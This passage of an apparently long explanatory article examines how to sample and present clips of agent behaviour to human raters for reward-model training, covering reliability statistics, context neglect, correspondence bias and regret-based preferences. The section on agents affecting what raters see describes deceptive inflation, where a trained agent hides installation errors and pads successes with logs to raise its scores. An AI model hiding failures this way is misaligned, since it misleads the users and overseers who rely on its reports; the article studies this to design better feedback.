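$$n = \frac{R(1-r)}{r(1-R)}$$

The correlation $r$ depends on the group of agents as well as the behaviour, because the same clips separate very different agents more easily than similar ones. Suppose clips correlate at 0.40 across a varied set of agents, and a developer then wants to rank versions of one agent that differ only half as much. The variance between agents falls to a quarter, while the variation from clip to clip stays the same. The correlation drops from 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6) to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6), or 0.14, and a reliability of 0.80 takes 24 clips instead of six. A developer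 comparing successive versions of one system should therefore measure $r$ on those versions.

The formula also doesn't always match what researchers find. In Murphy's 2005 study, single minutes from 15-minute conversations correlated on average at 0.68 with the rest of the conversation. By the formula's reasoning, three minutes should have reached about 0.83, but Murphy and colleagues report no overall gain from using two or three minutes. The shortfall could be partly due to chance, since the study had 50 participants, but it is a reason to test extra clips on real data before paying for them.

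### One or two minutes in place of the whole

High agreement between clips is useful only if the clips also represent the whole. The 2015 study measured this slice-whole validity by correlating each slice with the sum of the other slices, so that no slice was correlated with itself. Most correlations for gaze were above 0.65, and those for nods and smiles were generally above 0.50. Correlations for speaking time were usually below 0.60 and often below 0.50.

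How well a slice represented gestures and self-touching varied a great deal between settings. In the two laboratory studies, most slices of self-touching correlated above 0.60 with the rest. Among medical students who interviewed an actor playing a patient, the correlations were 0.08 for the first minute, 0.33 for the fifth and 0.42 for the ninth. A clip length that works for a behaviour in one setting may therefore fail for the same behaviour in another.

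Murphy and colleagues also report a more favourable result. For every behaviour except speaking time, the amount in the first 1.5 to 2 minutes correlated above 0.70 with the total over the five or six minutes. But the total includes those opening minutes, which raises the correlation. If minutes were completely unrelated to each other and equally variable, the first two of five would still correlate with the total at √(2/5), or 0.63, so 0.70 is only slightly higher than overlap alone would produce. The overlap helps in estimating the total for those five minutes, but not in estimating how a person usually behaves.

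Longer sessions have needed more footage, about 8 to 12 minutes in some studies that Murphy and Hall review. In one, Carcone and colleagues divided counselling sessions of 20 to 30 minutes into quarters and drew slices of one or two minutes at random from each quarter. They concluded that six two-minute slices, which add up to 40 to 60% of a session, captured the whole session sufficiently, and that four did only slightly worse. In other research, about eight minutes were enough for therapy sessions that averaged 28 minutes, and ten minutes represented mother-child interactions of more than 40 minutes.

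How high slice-whole validity has to be is partly a matter of opinion. In *The Reliability and Validity of the Thin Slice Technique*, Foster (2015) took three 30-second slices from the beginning, middle and end of visits to a doctor. Slice ratings of qualities such as trust and rapport had correlations of 0.33 to 0.49 with ratings of the full visit. Foster concluded that the two kinds of rating were not comparable. Murphy and Hall disagree, because correlations of this size are in line with other research on slices. By the formula in the previous section, the slice ratings would put two visits in the same order as the full ratings 61 to 66% of the time. That may be enough for a study of hundreds of visits, but a developer choosing between two versions of an agent would want closer agreement.

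#### Openings

The first slice of an interaction is often the least representative. In three of the four studies from 2015, it had the lowest average correlation with the rest. Murphy and Hall mention similar results from counselling interviews, where five-minute slices were most valid when taken after the first five minutes. Murphy and colleagues took all their slices from after the first minute when they compared counts with impression ratings in 2025.

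Openings may still be worth keeping, though. Murphy and Hall cite studies of medical visits and technical support calls in which the first minute or two helped to predict important outcomes for the patient or customer. A greeting can help predict how a visit will turn out even if it doesn't resemble the rest of the visit, so the designer has to decide whether the clips should predict outcomes or represent the whole interaction.

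AI agents may show a similar pattern. A coding agent often starts by reading files and making a plan, and people who see only a clip of this learn little about how the agent behaves when its tests fail. This is an inference from how such agents work, and a developer can't use the figures for people to decide how many minutes to skip.

### Another clip or another rater

Raters can agree perfectly about a clip that isn't typical of the person's behaviour. Hill, Charalambous and Kraft (2012), in *When Rater Reliability Is Not Enough*, criticise treating classroom observation scores as if they depended only on the quality of the teaching. Scores also depend on who the observers are and which lessons they see.

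*The Reliability of Classroom Observations by School Personnel* (Ho and Kane, 2013) separated these two sources of error in a study in Hillsborough County, Florida. 129 school administrators and fellow teachers scored videos of lessons by 67 teachers, and each observer gave 24 scores. The study was part of the Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) project, a large research partnership, whose report *Ensuring Fair and Reliable Measures of Effective Teaching* (2013) summarises the results.

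When a teacher's own administrator watched one lesson, reliability was 0.51. A second lesson raised it to 0.58 if the same administrator watched, and to 0.67 if a different administrator from the school did. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.68 for two scores with independent errors, which is very close to the result with two observers but well above the result with one observer watching twice.

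It is possible to work backwards from these figures. If the total variance of a single score is 1, then 0.51 of it reflects the teacher, about 0.25 is error that stays with the observer from lesson to lesson, and about 0.24 is error that changes with each lesson. The reliability of one observer who watches $n$ lessons is then

$$R(n) = \frac{0.51}{0.51 + 0.25 + 0.24/n}$$

Reliability can't rise above 0.67 (0.51 / 0.76), however many lessons that observer watches. Two administrators who watch one lesson each also reach 0.67. The split is approximate because the published figures are rounded, but it explains why more footage helps less than you'd expect from its cost when the same person watches all of it.

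One reason may be that first impressions last. Ho and Kane found that the good or bad impressions observers formed of a teacher in the first several videos tended to linger. Murphy and Hall raise a similar concern about the study in which three separate minutes of a medical interview received similar ratings of rapport. If raters watched the three minutes one after another, their impression of the first could have carried over to the others and made the minutes look more alike than they were.

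For feedback queries, this suggests giving different clips from one trajectory to different raters, and mixing them with clips of other agents so that raters can't tell which belong together. The exact division of error will differ for AI systems, but a developer can estimate it by having several raters judge several clips from each of several agents.

The classroom study also tested shorter viewings. Scores based on the first 15 minutes of a lesson, a third of its length, were about 60% as reliable as scores based on the full lesson. For a single administrator, reliability would be about 0.31. Three people who each watched 15 minutes would reach 0.57 if their errors were independent, compared with 0.51 for one person who watched a full lesson. The MET project suggests that adding three observers for 15 minutes each may be more economical than adding one for 45. It still recommends at least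 one or two full-length observations, because some of the teaching skills on the scoring form often didn't appear in the first 15 minutes.

### Rare failures

More clips quickly improve an estimate of typical behaviour. They are a slow way to find rare behaviour. If 1 clip in 100 contains a failure, the probability that 20 random clips all miss it is

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

A rater would need 299 clips to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the clips last a second or two and raters spend three to five seconds on each pair, they would finish in roughly 10 minutes. Reading 299 excerpts of a software agent's work, at five minutes each, would take about 25 hours.

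Seeing no failures in a few clips is weak evidence that failures are rare. If 20 clips show no failures, as many as 14% of all clips could still contain one, at the usual 95% confidence level.

These figures hold only if the clips are independent, and clips from the same run usually aren't. If 1 run in 20 has failures in a fifth of its clips and the other 19 have none, the overall rate is still 1 clip in 100. A rater who takes one clip from each of 20 randomly chosen runs has an 82% chance of missing the problem, as before. If all 20 clips come from one randomly chosen run, the chance rises to 95%, because that run probably has no failures. When runs differ, it is better to take a few clips from each of many runs.

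Rare failures also have little effect on average ratings. An agent that deletes a user's files in 1 clip out of 100 may have nearly the same average as one that never does. If raters never see a failure, the reward model has to use their judgments of other behaviour to predict how they would judge one.

### Where to take the clips from

Random sampling gives every part of a trajectory the same chance of selection, so the average over many samples is unbiased. A small sample can still be lopsided. Four clips from random positions will include one from each quarter of a trajectory only 9% of the time.

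**Evenly spaced sampling** guarantees that coverage, but it gives a biased sample if the behaviour repeats at the same interval. If a robot takes one stride per second and a rater sees one frame per second, the same leg will be forward in every frame. If a software agent writes a progress summary every 50 steps, a reviewer who opens every fiftieth step may see only summaries. The usual remedy is to divide the run into equal parts and pick a random position within each, as Carcone and colleagues did with counselling sessions. This is a sensible default for estimating how an agent typically behaves.

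**Event-triggered sampling** takes clips from around important events. *Medical communication and technology*, a study of decision aids in family medicine, examined the ten minutes of each consultation that led up to the decision. *Examining Nonverbal Communication in Dyadic Interactions With Virtual Humans* used a fixed start time for a similar purpose, with two-minute clips of medical students that began two minutes into a simulated conversation, when the virtual humans were likely to be upset. For an AI agent, the trigger could be a deleted file, a change to a test or a complaint from the user.

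Clips selected by an automatic detector are a biased sample. Suppose 100 of 10,000 clips contain failures, and the detector flags 300 clips, including 60 of the failures. Raters who check every flagged clip will find 60 failures, whereas 300 random clips would contain about three. But 20% of the flagged clips contain failures, compared with 1% of all clips, so using the flagged clips to estimate the agent's failure rate would overstate it twentyfold.

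The detector has also missed 40 failures, which are among the 9,700 clips that nobody has looked at. They may well be of a kind that the detector can't recognise. The only protection against this is to check a random sample of the unflagged clips, and it is weak because a sample of 300 would contain no failures 29% of the time. To estimate the overall rate, the developer multiplies the failure rate in the unflagged sample by 9,700, adds the failures in the flagged group and divides the total by 10,000.

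People with an interest in the result can also bias the selection. When teachers in the Florida study chose which of their own videos observers would see, their average scores went up. Their ranking stayed much the same, presumably because everyone chose flattering lessons. A developer who shows raters the best clips from every agent might still learn which agent is better, but not whether any is good enough to use.

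#### Selection during training

Christiano and colleagues found that, in some tasks, choosing the pairs of clips about which a reward model was most uncertain worked worse than choosing pairs at random. To estimate uncertainty, they trained three reward models at once, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and kept those on which the models' predictions differed most. They call this method a crude approximation and don't explain the failures in detail. Rater error can't be the reason, since those tests used synthetic labels. With human raters, the method may have another drawback, because the pairs it selects could include more of the close calls on which people are least consistent.

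The timing of queries also matters, because the agent's behaviour changes as it learns. For the simulated robots, the researchers used clips from an untrained agent for a quarter of the comparisons and spread the rest over training at a gradually falling rate. Contractors did not always keep to this schedule. When they worked in bursts, their labels could cluster in a narrow range of situations. Christiano and colleagues suggest this as one reason why human feedback often did slightly worse than synthetic feedback on Atari games. On one of the robot tasks, they traced irregular progress to a single contractor who had departed from the usual schedule.

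## What raters misjudge when the surrounding context is missing

Raters can misjudge even a well-chosen clip if it leaves out facts they need. Suppose an online shop's chatbot refuses a refund in one curt sentence. A rater who sees only that reply will probably call it rude and unhelpful. But the customer may have asked for short answers, and the shop may have told the chatbot to refuse refunds after 30 days.

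A rater shows *context neglect* when they haven't seen those instructions and judge the reply as if no such instructions could exist. If they have read the instructions and still conclude that the chatbot is unfriendly, they are making a different mistake, which psychologists call *correspondence bias*, the tendency to explain behaviour by what someone is like even when the situation explains it well enough. Showing more of the conversation can correct context neglect, but it does much less for correspondence bias because the rater already has the information.

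### Faces without bodies

Much of the emotion people see in a face comes from what surrounds it. Aviezer and colleagues pasted disgusted faces onto bodies in different poses. *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin* reports that when the body looked angry, participants called the disgusted face angry on 80% of trials. In a second experiment, the face appeared on either a man holding soiled underwear or a bodybuilder showing off his muscles. Participants classed 80% of the expressions as negative in the first picture and none in the second.

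Those pictures were composites, but in 2012 Aviezer, Trope and Todorov used real photographs of tennis players who had just won or lost a point. Viewers could tell winners from losers by the body, with or without the face, but not by the face alone. According to *Compositionality in the language of emotion*, Russell had found earlier that people who see only a face can't name the specific emotion but can tell whether the feeling is positive or negative. Viewers who saw only the tennis players' faces couldn't do even that. One weakness is that the researchers used the result of the point to measure the feeling, and a player may win a point and still be angry about the last one.

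A close crop can therefore change raters' judgments as well as direct their attention. If a designer crops a video of a robot to its gripper, raters can't see the arm's posture or the object's position, which they may have relied on. Raters can also give context too much weight. In the composites, context in the same picture led them to misread the face.

### Slow motion and camera position

People who see an act in slow motion are more likely to judge it intentional, because the person in the video seems to have had more time to think. Caruso, Burns and Converse (2016) found this in *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent*. They ran four experiments with 1,610 people, using surveillance footage of a murder and replays of violent contact in American football.

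The researchers also used viewers' verdicts on the murder to simulate juries. Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* reports that out of 1,000 simulated juries, 39 were unanimous for conviction at regular speed and 150 in slow motion. Requiring unanimity makes the difference look larger than it is for individuals. If twelve jurors decide independently, the share of viewers who would convict only has to rise from 76% to 85% to produce those figures.

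Viewers still felt that the gunman had longer to act even when they were told how much time had really passed. In four more experiments with 2,737 people, which Medical Xpress (2016) also reports, showing viewers both speeds reduced the bias but did not remove it.

In *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, Mather and Breivik (2020) challenge how far this result extends, noting that the football experiment used a single tackle and participants who were not experts. They showed 80 professional English football officials 60 incidents from foreign leagues, split equally between those that had earned a red card, a yellow card and only a free kick. The officials called 53.8% of incidents deliberate in slow motion and 56.3% in real time, a difference that was not statistically significant. Slow motion made yellow-card incidents look less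 serious and red-card incidents more serious, so the officials separated the two more clearly.

However, their experiment also changed how much play the officials saw. Every clip lasted six seconds on screen, so at quarter speed it covered only 1.5 seconds of play and showed less of what led up to the contact. This is realistic, because video referees work with replays of that kind, but it makes the effect of speed alone hard to determine. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* found that slow motion led referees to choose harsher penalties, although Mather and Breivik note that it did not change the referees' accuracy. The effect on ordinary viewers of violent footage is well supported, but it doesn't seem to hold for every viewer and every event.

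Football's rule-makers advise officials to use slow motion for facts, such as the point of contact, and normal speed for the intensity of a challenge. Slow motion can likewise help people rating robots see whether the gripper touched the cup, but they should watch a movement at normal speed to judge whether it looks careless.

Camera position can have a similar influence. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage* compared recordings from a camera worn by the person acting with recordings from a car's dashboard. A body camera shows little of its wearer, and viewers judged the wearer's acts less intentional when they watched its footage. In one experiment, some viewers also read that a baby had been injured and that the person shot was an innocent father, but this did not significantly change how intentional they thought the acts were.

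### Sentences, documents and conversations

The best-known comparison of small and large pieces of text comes from machine translation. In 2018 Microsoft researchers reported that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did, based on ratings of single sentences. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk had professional translators compare the machine's translations with human ones, both as isolated sentences and as whole documents. When judging which version kept the meaning better, the translators preferred the machine's for 50% of isolated sentences and the human's for 41%. With whole documents, they preferred the machine's 37% of the time and the human's 52%. The rest were ties.

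A translated sentence can be good by itself but wrong in context. If a company's name appears in three different forms in one article, each sentence looks fine, and only someone who reads all three will notice the inconsistency. The 2018 translation system is long out of date, but current chatbots can make the same sort of error across the turns of a conversation.

Context also affected how well translators agreed, sometimes for the worse. Sheila Castilho later found that they agreed less when they gave a whole document a single score than when they scored sentences. Presumably this is because a single score has to combine many good and bad passages, which people weigh differently. In later work, she favoured scoring one sentence at a time with the rest of the text in view. For chatbots, this would mean asking raters about a single reply while showing them the whole conversation.

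Sometimes the missing context is the kind of situation in which the behaviour occurred. Bian, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What People Choose Not to Say*, collected 29,480 clips of up to 12 seconds from films and from games of Werewolf, in which players hide their roles. AI agents labelled how each speaker handled information, using the complete video and other sources, such as a screenplay. The AI models under test were given only the clip. Bian and colleagues warn that different situations can produce similar clips, so the clip may not contain enough information to determine the answer, even when the label is correct.

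In their data, speakers withheld part of the truth in 17.1% of film clips and evaded the question in 3.6%. In the games, the figures were 20.0% and 41.6%. If a clip looks equally typical of withholding and of evasion, the chance that the speaker is withholding is 17.1 / (17.1 + 3.6), or 83%, for a film clip. For a game clip, it is 32%. A one-line label saying where the clip comes from would change the best answer.

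### Instructions that raters know about

In *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Jones and Harris (1967) gave 51 American students a short essay about Cuba under Fidel Castro, supposedly from another student's exam. The exam question had told the writer to defend Castro's Cuba, to criticise it, or to choose a side. The readers estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for).

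Readers rated how pro-Castro each writer really was. When writers had chosen their side, those who defended Castro averaged 59.6 and those who criticised him averaged 17.4. When the exam question had dictated the side, the averages were 44.1 and 22.9. Readers took the instruction into account, but the gap between the two groups only halved. Two further experiments had much the same result.

| Material | Gap, side chosen | Gap, side assigned | Share remaining |
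|---|---|---|---|
| Exam essay on Cuba | 42.2 | 21.2 | 50% |
| Draft of a debate speech on Cuba | 34.8 | 17.6 | 51% |
| Recorded speech on segregation, northern speaker | 52.4 | 29.8 | 57% |
| Recorded speech on segregation, southern speaker | 51.9 | 25.3 | 49% |

(The scale for the recorded speeches ran from 15 to 105.)

The readers had noticed the instruction. In the debate experiment, those who read an assigned speech for Castro rated the writer's freedom at 2.08 on average, where 7 meant complete freedom. Some readers first had to write an assigned speech themselves, which should have reminded them how little such a speech reveals, but their estimates of the writer's views were no different from those of other readers. In the third experiment, the speaker received a list of ready-made arguments, so raters had less reason to think he had thought of them himself, but the effect remained.

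Jones and Harris also tested writers who did not fully follow their instructions, including some who were told to attack Castro but wrote a balanced piece. Readers placed them at about 40, roughly the same as writers who were told to defend Castro and did so. Resisting an instruction should reveal more about someone's views than following one, but readers hardly made the distinction. A rater could make the same mistake with a chatbot that adds a warning despite instructions not to.

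The basic finding has held up in a much larger sample. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) had 7,197 people in many countries read an essay for or against the death penalty and told them that the writer had been assigned the position. On a scale from 1 to 15, readers still rated the writer's own support for the death penalty at 10.98 on average when the essay was in favour and 4.45 when it was against. The effect was stronger when readers found the essay persuasive. An earlier, much smaller study found a gap of 7.5 points among Americans but only 2.3 among Japanese students, so the size of the effect may depend on who the raters are.

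#### Is it a mistake?

Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, argue that readers may be reasoning well when they infer a writer's opinion from an assigned essay. The instruction would make the essay worthless as evidence only if everyone obeyed it. They cite an experiment in which fewer than 70% of students agreed to write in favour of a controversial school policy. If 70 out of 100 students agreed, including all 50 who supported the policy, the other 20 writers would be opponents. A reader who knew this should be 50/70, or 71%, confident that the writer supported the policy, compared with 50% before reading the essay.

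They show that a model of this kind can reproduce several classic results, including those of Jones and Harris. Morris and Larrick had earlier asked readers how likely they thought people were to comply, and found that the readers' conclusions about writers were consistent with those beliefs. This is a good reason not to treat the whole gap as an error.

The defence is weaker for AI systems, which follow most ordinary instructions about tone, length or which side to argue. If 99% of the opponents in the example had complied, an essay in favour should raise the reader's confidence that its writer agrees with it only from 50% to 50.3%. A rater who judges a chatbot by a standard that is reasonable for students will read far too much into its compliance.

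Some evidence suggests that people do worse than this with machines. In *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?* (Edwards and Edwards, 2022), 231 Americans watched a person or a humanoid robot give a one-minute speech for or against legal medical marijuana. They learned whether the speaker had chosen the position or been assigned it, then guessed what the speaker truly believed, from 1 (opposes legalisation) to 7 (supports it).

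| Speaker | Position | Speech in favour | Speech against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Chosen | 5.72 | 3.81 | 1.91 |
| Human | Assigned | 5.31 | 4.00 | 1.31 |
| Robot | Chosen | 5.91 | 2.62 | 3.29 |
| Robot | Assigned | 5.63 | 2.48 | 3.15 |

Viewers stayed at the midpoint of the scale when judging the beliefs of a person who had to argue the unpopular side, but they concluded that a robot in the same position opposed legalisation. The assignment made almost no difference to how they judged the robot. They were also more confident in their judgments of robots than of people. With about 29 viewers for each version, the individual averages are rough, but the difference between human and robot speakers was clear. The researchers had scripted both speeches, and it isn't obvious that the robot had any belief to guess.

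For this reason, feedback queries should ask about the behaviour rather than the chatbot's disposition. Raters can answer "Is this reply polite?" from the text, but when asked "Is this chatbot polite?" they are likely to overlook the instruction the chatbot was given, and even those who are told about it may still keep half of their first impression. Developers who want to know how a chatbot behaves by default should collect replies without the instruction rather than ask raters to subtract its effect.

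### When the agent affects what raters see

In the psychological studies, a researcher decided what to leave out, but an AI agent can itself affect what raters see, and training may reward it for doing so. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, the paper by Lang and colleagues that discusses OpenAI's robot hand, models raters who see only part of each run. They judge what probably happened in the rest and score the run at the value they expect it to have. Even raters who do this without mistakes will score some runs too high and others too low.

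Averaged over many runs, this gives

$$\text{score} = \text{true value} + E^{+} - E^{-}$$

where $E^{+}$ is the average amount by which raters overestimate runs, counting the other runs as zero, and $E^{-}$ is the average amount by which they underestimate them.

Suppose training finds the agent with the highest possible score, but another agent has a higher true value. The trained agent scores at least as well despite being worth less, so raters' overestimation minus their underestimation, $E^{+} - E^{-}$, must be larger for the trained agent. Raters must therefore overestimate it more than the better agent, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the greater overestimation *deceptive inflation*, which includes hiding failures. They call the reduced underestimation *overjustification*, where the agent gives up some real value to make its good work more visible.

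Suppose an agent installs software and a rater sees only the screen. The agent gets the result of the installation before it chooses what to display. A blank screen could mean success or failure, since many programs print nothing when they succeed. Suppose also that the rater believes five out of six blank screens mean the installation worked.

| Result | What the agent does | True value | Rater's score |
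|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Shows the error | 0 | 0 |
| Failure | Hides the error, leaving a blank screen | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Success | Works quietly, leaving a blank screen | 1 | 0.8 |
| Success | Prints a long log of its work | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A hidden error is worth less than a visible one because the user finds it later. The long log is a slight drawback because someone has to scroll through it. The score for a blank screen is 5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × (−0.2), or 0.8.

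If 70% of installations succeed, the best agent works quietly when it succeeds and shows the error when it fails. Its true value is 0.70, but raters underestimate it and give it an average score of 0.56. An agent trained on these scores learns to hide every error and print a log after every success. Its average score rises to 0.87, while its true value falls to 0.57. Raters never underestimate this agent, and they overestimate it by 0.30 on average.

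By then every blank screen is a failure, and a rater who noticed this would stop scoring blank screens at 0.8. The theorem assumes that raters' beliefs stay the same, so it applies to raters who don't learn what the agent has started to do. It also assumes that training finds the agent with the best possible score, which real training only approximates, and it doesn't give the size of the loss.

A developer who knew exactly what raters believed could sometimes correct for those beliefs. But Lang and colleagues also show that in other cases, different goals would produce the same answers from raters, so no amount of feedback on the same material could distinguish those goals. Changing what raters see is more promising. In the example, a program that checks whether the software runs would remove the advantage of both hiding errors and printing the log.

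### What recent studies show their raters

In *RideWay*, Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that book rides for customers in Chinese. Three language models first decided whether each run had succeeded, using a list of requirements and the state of the booking system. People then compared pairs of runs that had passed and chose the more efficient one, so they did not have to work out from the dialogue whether a booking really existed. They saw the task and both full transcripts, but not which models had produced them or how many steps each had taken.

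Han and colleagues fitted a formula to these choices that penalises extra messages to the customer and extra tool calls, such as database searches. On new tasks, it predicted people's choices 90.6% of the time when the runs differed in the number of messages. When the runs differed only in tool calls, it did no better than chance, and the raters also agreed least about these. An extra search may be wasted effort, or the agent may need it to check that a pickup point suits the customer. The raters saw full transcripts and still could not settle this, so they probably needed a clearer definition of wasted effort more than additional context.

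In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) made pairs of customer-service conversations by giving the same agent two different instructions, for example to be cold in one and warm in the other. Six people judged 150 pairs, with three people per pair, and the majority agreed with the intended order only 73% of the time. After two small language models filtered out pairs without a visible difference, agreement rose to 85% on the remaining 104. So an agent's instructions are useful context for a rater, but the developer still needs to look at the behaviour rather than assume that the agent followed them.

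Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, studied how well language models find errors in the work of customer-service and coding agents. The models judged each step after seeing only the earlier ones. Three experienced data scientists, who could see the whole trajectory, then checked the steps that the models had flagged. In one example, a model had flagged a coding agent's reasonable intermediate step too early. The three data scientists agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa) of 0.78, though this figure comes from only 15 trajectories.

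The raters also saw the models' criticisms, which may have brought their opinions closer together. They checked only flagged steps, so the study can show how many flagged errors were real but not how many errors the models missed. Raters thought about 12% of even the best model's flags were in the wrong place.

### Choosing what to show

The right context depends on the question. The table gives a starting point, based mostly on the reasoning above and not on direct tests.

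| Question for the rater | What to show with the clip |
|---|---|
| Is this reply polite? | The message it answers, and any request about style |
| Does this reply fit the conversation? | All earlier turns |
| Did the agent follow its instructions? | Every instruction still in force, including early ones |
| Was this step sensible at the time? | What the agent had seen by then, without later events |
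| Did the task succeed? | The final files or database, or the result of an independent check |
| Is the agent's report accurate? | The report beside a log of what the agent did |

Later events can reveal an error that nobody could see at the time, but they can also make a sensible decision look foolish because it turned out badly, so raters need to use them with particular care. Even a complete record of the run can't show effects that appear only after the run has ended.

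Judging behaviour in context takes time. Checking flagged steps in *Counsel* took about 20 minutes for each customer-service trajectory and 30 for each coding trajectory, or about 82 hours for all 225 trajectories in the dataset. Raters could have answered 73,500 questions about pairs of short clips in that time, at four seconds each. Checking a trajectory without any flags takes even longer. Pisupati and colleagues cite a figure of about two hours for coding tasks from a popular benchmark.

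Reading the context also takes attention, and a rater with a complete transcript may still miss the line that matters, as in the user studies described earlier. A designer who knows which instruction is relevant should put it next to the reply. A short summary of everything else saves reading, but whoever writes it decides what to leave out. If the agent writes the summary itself, it has the same opportunity to hide failures as the agent with the blank screen.

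One compromise is to show the clip first and let raters open the rest. This works when they can tell that something is missing, such as the question a chatbot is answering. When the clip looks complete, as it did with OpenAI's robot hand, this approach fails, and the designer has to decide in advance which facts everyone will see.

#### When to accept "can't tell"

Sometimes the deciding fact isn't available, or finding it would take more effort than the answer is worth. Raters should then be able to say that they can't tell. Suppose this applies to 300 of 1,000 pairs and raters get 90% of the others right. If they have to choose every time, and so guess on those 300, they will get 780 answers right. If they can decline, the developer gets 700 answers, of which 630 are correct, and loses only guesses. The benefit is greater if raters who can't tell would all choose the run that looks tidier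 instead of guessing at random, because that would add a shared error to the training data.

"Can't tell" should be a separate answer from "equally good". A tie trains the reward model, while a pair marked "can't tell" is left out of training. If raters answer "equally good" because they can't see whether either installation worked, the tie trains the model to score a hidden failure as highly as a success. The six people in *PADMÉ* had to choose one conversation each time, but they also marked whether they were certain, leaning or guessing. This keeps weak preferences and lets the developer remove the guesses later.

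Dropping these pairs is also risky when the agent controls what raters see. If raters decline to judge any blank screens, the reward model never receives a low score for one. It has to estimate their value from other runs, and the estimate may be high enough that the agent keeps hiding its errors. Giving raters more material is worthwhile here, at least for some runs. The developer can check a random sample of the blank screens to see whether the software works, and give raters the result. Raters can also mark the agent down if it could have reported the error and didn't.

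## Whether raters judge rewards, decisions or outcomes

Even when raters have the right context, they can disagree about a clip because they are judging different things. Knox and colleagues compare two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is speeding towards a bad crash, but the clip ends before it happens. In the second, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. A rater who counts only the damage shown will prefer the first clip, but Knox and colleagues suspect that most people will prefer the second.

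The standard training method, based on the Bradley-Terry formula, also counts only the rewards inside each clip. If raters base their answers on what happens after the clip, or on how well the driver reacted, the method will train the reward model on a wrong interpretation of those answers.

### Three ways to score a clip

*Partial return* is the sum of the rewards received within a clip:

$$\text{partial return} = \sum_t r_t$$

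The other two measures also need a value for each situation. Write $V(s)$ for the total reward that an agent can expect from situation $s$ onwards if it makes the best possible decisions. *Change in expected return* is how much better or worse the agent's prospects have become by the end of the clip, counting what it has already received:

$$\text{change in expected return} = \sum_t r_t + V(s_{\text{end}}) - V(s_{\text{start}})$$

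*Regret* is how far the decisions in the clip fall short of the best available ones. It has nothing to do with how anyone feels. Write $Q(s, a)$ for the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then makes the best decisions. Then

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \left[ V(s_t) - Q(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

If chance plays no part, regret is the change in expected return with the sign reversed. Here are the two cars with invented numbers.

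| | Speeding car | Scraped car |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards in the clip | 0 | −5 |
| Value at the start | 10 | 5 |
| Value at the end | −50 | 10 |
| Partial return | 0 | −5 |
| Change in expected return | −60 | 0 |
| Regret | 60 | 0 |

The speeding car's best expected return fell from 10 to −50, so its driver lost 60. The scraped car's best expected return was 5, and its driver made no mistakes, because accepting a scrape of −5 to reach a situation worth 10 was the way to get it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater should choose the speeding car 99% of the time if they judge by partial return, but almost never if they judge by regret.

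The measures rank these clips differently because the clips leave out the rest of the trajectory. When two complete runs begin in the same situation, their start values cancel and no reward remains after the end, so partial return and change in expected return always rank the runs the same way. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) relies on this by having simulated raters compare whole runs by total reward, because partial return on clips doesn't match human judgments. However, comparing whole runs gives less information about which moment made the difference.

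#### When luck plays a part

Regret and change in expected return can differ when chance affects the result. Suppose a coding agent wants to delete a folder. Checking the contents first takes one minute and prevents any loss. Deleting without checking does no harm 19 times out of 20, but otherwise destroys work that takes 100 minutes to redo. Not checking therefore loses five minutes on average, so the agent should check.

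| Clip | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks, then deletes | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Doesn't check, loses nothing | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Doesn't check, loses the work | −100 | −99 | 4 |

Regret is four minutes for both careless clips because the agent made the same decision in each. The other two measures depend on how things turned out. A rater who always picks the better result will prefer the careless agent to the careful one in 19 comparisons out of 20.

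### The delivery game

To find out which measure better describes people's preferences, Knox and colleagues built a simple game in which a van crosses a 10 × 10 grid to make a delivery. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50. Each move loses one point, or two on brick, while coins add a point and roadblocks take one away. People recruited online learned the rules, with points described as dollars, and played several rounds. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. After the researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained.

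The researchers had set the rewards themselves, so they could calculate every path's partial return and regret and test how well each measure predicted people's choices. They scored the predictions with the cross-entropy loss from the first section. A lower loss means a better prediction.

| Prediction based on | Average loss | Equivalent probability for the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.69 | 50% |
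| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

(The last column converts each loss into the probability that would give the same loss if it were the same for every answer.)

Regret is a better predictor than partial return, but neither predicts individual answers very well. A more direct test used pairs of clips whose partial returns always differed by the same amount. People's choices still correlated at 0.3 or more with how much the van's prospects had improved, so something beyond the rewards in the clips affected what they chose.

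The study used only one small grid world, and its raters had just learned what everything in it was worth. People judging a chatbot have no such list of values. The game also had no randomness, so regret was the same as the change in expected return with the sign reversed. The results therefore can't show whether people were judging the van's decisions or the situation it ended up in.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports several later experiments that each included a group without special training. In all four of these groups that played games without chance, regret matched more answers than partial return did. One of the games was new, with a spaceship and different rewards, and there regret matched 73% of answers and partial return 60%. But the new game was still played on a grid, and the research team overlaps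 with the earlier one.

#### Other formulas

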